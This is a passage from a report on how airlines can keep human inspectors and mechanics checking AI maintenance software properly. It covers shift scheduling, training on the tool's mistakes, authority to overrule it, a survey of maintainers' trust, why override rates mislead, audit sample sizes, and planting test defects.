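The table assumes five minutes per image and an inspector who finds 80 per cent of what the software missed, which may be optimistic.

| Panels | Share that are wet | Share of wet panels the software misses | Hours per extra wet panel found |
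|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 5% | About 520 |
| With a repair type new to the software | 0.4% | 50% | About 52 |
| From a batch with poor seals | 4% | 5% | About 52 |
| From that batch, with the new repair | 4% | 50% | About 5 |

Except where a missed defect could bring down the aircraft, the airline should concentrate blinded checks on unfamiliar repairs and suspect batches, where the same effort would find ten to a hundred times as many wet panels as among ordinary panels. It should also check a small random sample of ordinary panels, because it may not know where the software is weak.

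### Shifts, breaks and handovers

An inspector with six free hours in a shift can read 72 images at five minutes each. If a manager sends 200, the inspector will only glance at most of them, whatever the procedure requires. Key and colleagues report estimates that failure to follow procedures contributes to between 40.5 and 87 per cent of maintenance-related events, so a written rule to read every image properly would be a weak safeguard.

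Hospitals have also had trouble with second checks of medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that workload, time pressure, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse hindered double-checking. Some nurses also skipped checks they considered unnecessary. In *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28 per cent of the nurses surveyed agreed that the double-check was often a superficial routine, but only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks.

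Interruptions had no measurable effect on accuracy in the rail simulation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from nurses, because an interruption may do little harm to a check in progress but still prevent someone from starting a check or returning to finish one.

Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a 30-minute break, so an airline could have inspectors read images in half-hour blocks and do physical work in between. With four blocks a shift, each inspector would read 24 images instead of the 96 that fit into eight hours. Reading the 4,881 unmarked panels would then take about 203 shifts instead of 51. The total reading time would stay the same, but the airline would need a qualified person on four times as many shifts. This schedule may be excessive for inspectors who control their own pace.

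Research on industrial injuries generally finds higher risk at night and towards the end of long shifts. This is a reason to schedule the most monotonous image reading early in a shift, and by day if the aircraft's timetable allows. The studies measured injuries, not missed cracks, so an airline can't use them to work out how many hours an inspector can safely read images.

In Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World* (2025), human-performance specialist Antonio Cortés describes software that predicts when fatigue will be high, recommends postponing non-critical inspections and assigns a second technician. Another specialist in the same article, Phillip Jasper, cautions that AI is not yet reliable enough to detect fatigue. The article is a sponsored feature, and these are expert opinions that are not based on a trial.

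Handover is a weak point because only one person may know about a doubt over the software. The engineer who saw the odd chart for the helicopter G-WNSR meant to tell his supervisor but forgot. His doubt would more likely have been followed up if he had written it on the task card as soon as it arose, and if the paperwork had required someone to resolve it before release.

The order of a handover note may matter too. A note reading "Software says pressure sensor" encourages the next engineer to fit a new one. Starting with the facts (third warning in five weeks, second sensor normal each time, plug not yet tested) and putting the software's suggestion last makes it easier for the engineer to consider the plug. This applies the reasoning behind blinded checks to handovers, but it is not a tested method. Evidence from hospitals does support structured handovers in general. Hospitals that introduced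 a routine called I-PASS for junior doctors recorded fewer medical errors afterwards.

### Training on the software's mistakes

Warning people about automation bias doesn't prevent it, but telling them where a particular tool fails gives them something to look for. A course on the panel tool might show ten images in which the tool mistook water for repair filler, explain what the two have in common, and have inspectors practise telling them apart. The airline would need to update these examples for each new version of the software.

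Letting trainees practise with a tool that sometimes fails may work better than telling them about its failures. In a small laboratory experiment with a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave some participants wrong advice from a diagnostic aid during training and only told others that it could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not fully.

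Showing inspectors too many of the tool's errors in training could lead them to reject good advice. If a tool is usually right but errs on half the practice images, inspectors will learn the warning signs but overestimate how often it errs. Trainers can tell them the real error rate and include enough correct results for them to practise accepting good advice.

Training can also make people do their checks more often. Zhao and colleagues found improvements when hospitals combined teaching with visual reminders and forms for both nurses to sign, and when they gave continuing feedback. The evaluations were few and inconsistent, and doing more checks may not catch more errors.

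Mechanics need to diagnose faults themselves to keep up the skill. Bainbridge suggested that process operators could take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In a hangar, the software could withhold its answer for one fault in ten until the mechanic had recorded a diagnosis. But at a base with 100 hydraulic faults a year and 20 mechanics, each mechanic would diagnose a hydraulic fault without the software's answer only once every two years on average.

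Archived faults are a better source of practice. A mechanic could work through one old case a month, using the readings and records available at the time, and then see the software's answer and what fixed the fault. This would provide far more practice than the live faults, and the trainer could include cases that the software got wrong. Testing is needed to show whether this preserves a mechanic's skill on a real aircraft. The specialists in Aviation Maintenance Magazine also recommend exercises that mix hands-on and digital work, and training people to question the software, but they report no measured results.

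### Authority to reject advice

Suppose that, 90 minutes before departure, an inspector sees possible water in a panel that the tool has passed. The inspector needs an hour for a second scan, access to the repair history, and the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground in the meantime. Without the hour or the history, the inspector can object but can't find out whether the panel contains water.

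Certifying staff can already withhold a release signature, but a planner may have less power over the corrosion model. If the operations department must agree before an aircraft loses a day of flying, the planner can only ask for an earlier inspection. An airline that says the planner oversees the model should let the planner order that inspection, and should require anyone who reverses the order to sign for the reversal.

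Schedule pressure works against this authority. The UK Civil Aviation Authority observed in its 2002 guide that maintenance staff often work under considerable time pressure and know how important departure times are. Key and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that each hour of delay to a Boeing 747-400 costs $17,000. That cost is apparent immediately, whereas a defect that an engineer lets through may not show for months.

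Cautious inspectors also look bad if managers judge each decision by its result. Suppose a second scan is worth doing whenever a panel has a 3 per cent chance of being wet. At that level of risk, about 97 of every 100 second scans will find nothing, and the delays they caused will seem needless. It is fairer to judge inspectors by whether they had good reason for doubt at the time.

Fear of blame can also lead engineers to follow the software's advice. They can blame the tool if they follow advice that turns out to be wrong, but they have to defend their own judgement if they reject advice that was correct. Key and colleagues criticise the traditional "blame and train" response to errors. After the helicopter crash near Las Vegas, the accident database recorded a "maintenance failure" because a technician had not followed the procedure, although other staff had also missed the error.

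Jasper recommends a set procedure for cases in which AI and expert judgement conflict, so that people can raise them without fear of repercussions. It would help if the person who settles these cases were not also responsible for punctuality. Foote (2026) suggests in *From Reactive to Predictive* that financial incentives aligning safety with economic decisions could speed up the adoption of predictive maintenance. A bonus based only on departure times would give an engineer who wants another scan a financial reason not to request it.

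### What maintainers say they want

Maintainers consider it very important to be able to overrule AI. *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* draws on 102 complete responses to an online survey, collected by researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University between June 2025 and February 2026. Of the respondents, 36 per cent were technicians, 33 per cent were maintenance managers and the rest were classed as "other".

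| Question | Agree, or "very" or "extremely" | Neutral, or "somewhat" | Disagree, or "not so" or "not at all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks? | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| How confident are you that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 21% | 52% | 28% |
| How confident are you in the safety and reliability of AI? | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Would you trust an AI agent to decide without you? | 29% | 34% | 36% |
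| How important is it to be able to override AI and stay informed? | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| How important is training on the specific system? | 79% | 15% | 6% |

The paper's headline figures are more favourable to AI than this table. It reports that 72 per cent of respondents believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but most of them were only "somewhat" confident. The result showing a strong wish to override AI holds however the middle answers are counted.

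The sample is small, and people chose whether to respond. Even if it had been random, 37 per cent of the sample trusting AI would mean that the true share of maintainers could be between about 28 and 47 per cent. The questions also concerned AI in general, and someone may trust an engine forecast but not a chatbot. People who want to override AI may not do so with passengers waiting at the gate.

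A larger group seems similarly cautious. In the survey for EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, aviation professionals' comfort with, trust in and acceptance of AI averaged 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds of them rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses.

The Embry-Riddle researchers see the low level of trust as a problem the industry should correct, largely through explanation and training. They are right only if the tools deserve more trust than they get. An airline does not benefit if its inspectors learn to trust a tool that misses half of the wet panels that have a new kind of repair.

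### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The *override rate*, the share of the software's advice that people reject, is easy to collect because the software already records it. If $e$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong advice that people reject and $u$ the share of correct advice that they reject, then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,u$$

One known figure can't determine three unknown ones. In the table, each inspector receives 1,000 pieces of advice and rejects 20.

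| Inspector | Wrong advice received | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2% |
| C | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% |

Inspectors A, B and C all override 2 per cent of the AI's advice. Inspector A is excellent, B rejects almost only good advice, and C accepts wrong advice 180 times. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart. Setting a target for it would make matters worse, because an inspector can reach any rate by rejecting advice at random.

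A change in the rate is more informative. If the rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent in the month after a software update, either the software has improved or people have started checking less, and the airline should find out which.

### Auditing decisions

In an audit, experienced inspectors re-examine a sample of past decisions without seeing the tool's output or the original finding. The sample should include both accepted and rejected advice, so that the audit can find wrong advice that inspectors accepted and correct advice that they rejected. Because rejections are few, the airline can usually audit all of them.

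Errors among accepted advice should be rare, so the sample has to be large. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ decisions is $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the airline needs enough decisions to make an error-free audit unlikely (5 per cent or less) if the claim is false:

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

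That means checking about 3,000 decisions without finding an error, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If the auditors find one error, they need to check about 4,700 decisions to support the same claim. Auditors who miss one error in five need to check about 3,750 decisions without finding an error, instead of 3,000.

Even a perfect audit result can be misleading about oversight. In the earlier example, only one of the 4,881 unmarked panels is wet, so an inspector who accepted every clean result without opening an image would be wrong about once in 4,900 decisions. The claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 would be true, and an audit of 3,000 such decisions would probably find no errors. That result would reflect the software's performance and the rarity of water, not any checking by the inspector.

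Defects found later are a useful supplement, though they emerge slowly. When a mechanic finds water in a panel, the airline can retrieve the previous image, look for the patch, and check whether the tool marked it and whether the inspector overruled the tool. A few such cases can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to audit, but they are too few to give a reliable rate.

### Planting defects

To measure whether inspectors catch defects that the software misses, the airline has to know where some of those defects are. Airport security does this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has reported the weapon or let the bag pass, the machine records the result and shows them that the weapon was fictional. Supervisors can therefore calculate each screener's detection rate without waiting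 for real weapons to appear.

Suppose an airline plants 50 images of wet panels that the tool has wrongly passed, and inspectors find 45. The detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. The lower limit $L$ is the rate at which finding 45 or more would have a chance of only 2.5 per cent:

$$\sum_{k=45}^{50} \binom{50}{k} L^k (1-L)^{50-k} = 0.025$$

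The upper limit is the detection rate at which finding 45 or fewer would be equally unlikely. So the inspectors might be missing as few as 1 such panel in 30, or more than 1 in 5. If they had found 450 out of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87 to 92 per cent.

Smaller groups give even less certainty. A day shift might find 24 of 25 planted defects and a night shift 21 of 25. Even if there were no real difference between the shifts, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the result is weak evidence of a problem on the night shift.

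Planting defects also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding 50 wet panels to a batch of 5,000 that contains 20 raises the base rate from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. This helps while the programme runs, but the measured rate will overstate how well inspectors would do if the airline stopped planting defects. Inspectors may also come to recognise the planted images, so the airline needs a large and changing stock of them. Images of real wet panels from its own records would be better than drawn patches, and the stock should also include some sound panels to show how often inspectors reject good ones.

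Finding planted errors doesn't prove that people follow the checking procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff identified or avoided a median of 6 of the 8 planted problems, but carried out only 1 of the 7 steps in the double-check.

Tests that use planted defects need more safeguards in aircraft maintenance than in baggage screening. Nobody should damage a part or fit a faulty one to test an inspector. Planted defects should appear only in copies of images or on sample panels kept away from the aircraft, and never in the maintenance record. Before the aircraft is released, the software should reveal every planted image and require someone to confirm that each is gone from the work list. If that step fails, the aircraft should stay on the ground until a person has separated the real findings from the planted ones.

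The most dangerous mistake would be to dismiss a real defect as a test. An inspector who reports water should therefore treat it as real until the system confirms that the image was a test, and a test image should never replace the only view of a real panel. Inspectors should know that the airline uses test images and should see their own results. The airline should use those results for training and staffing rather than punishment, because inspectors who fear being punished for missing a test image may report every faint patch to protect themselves.
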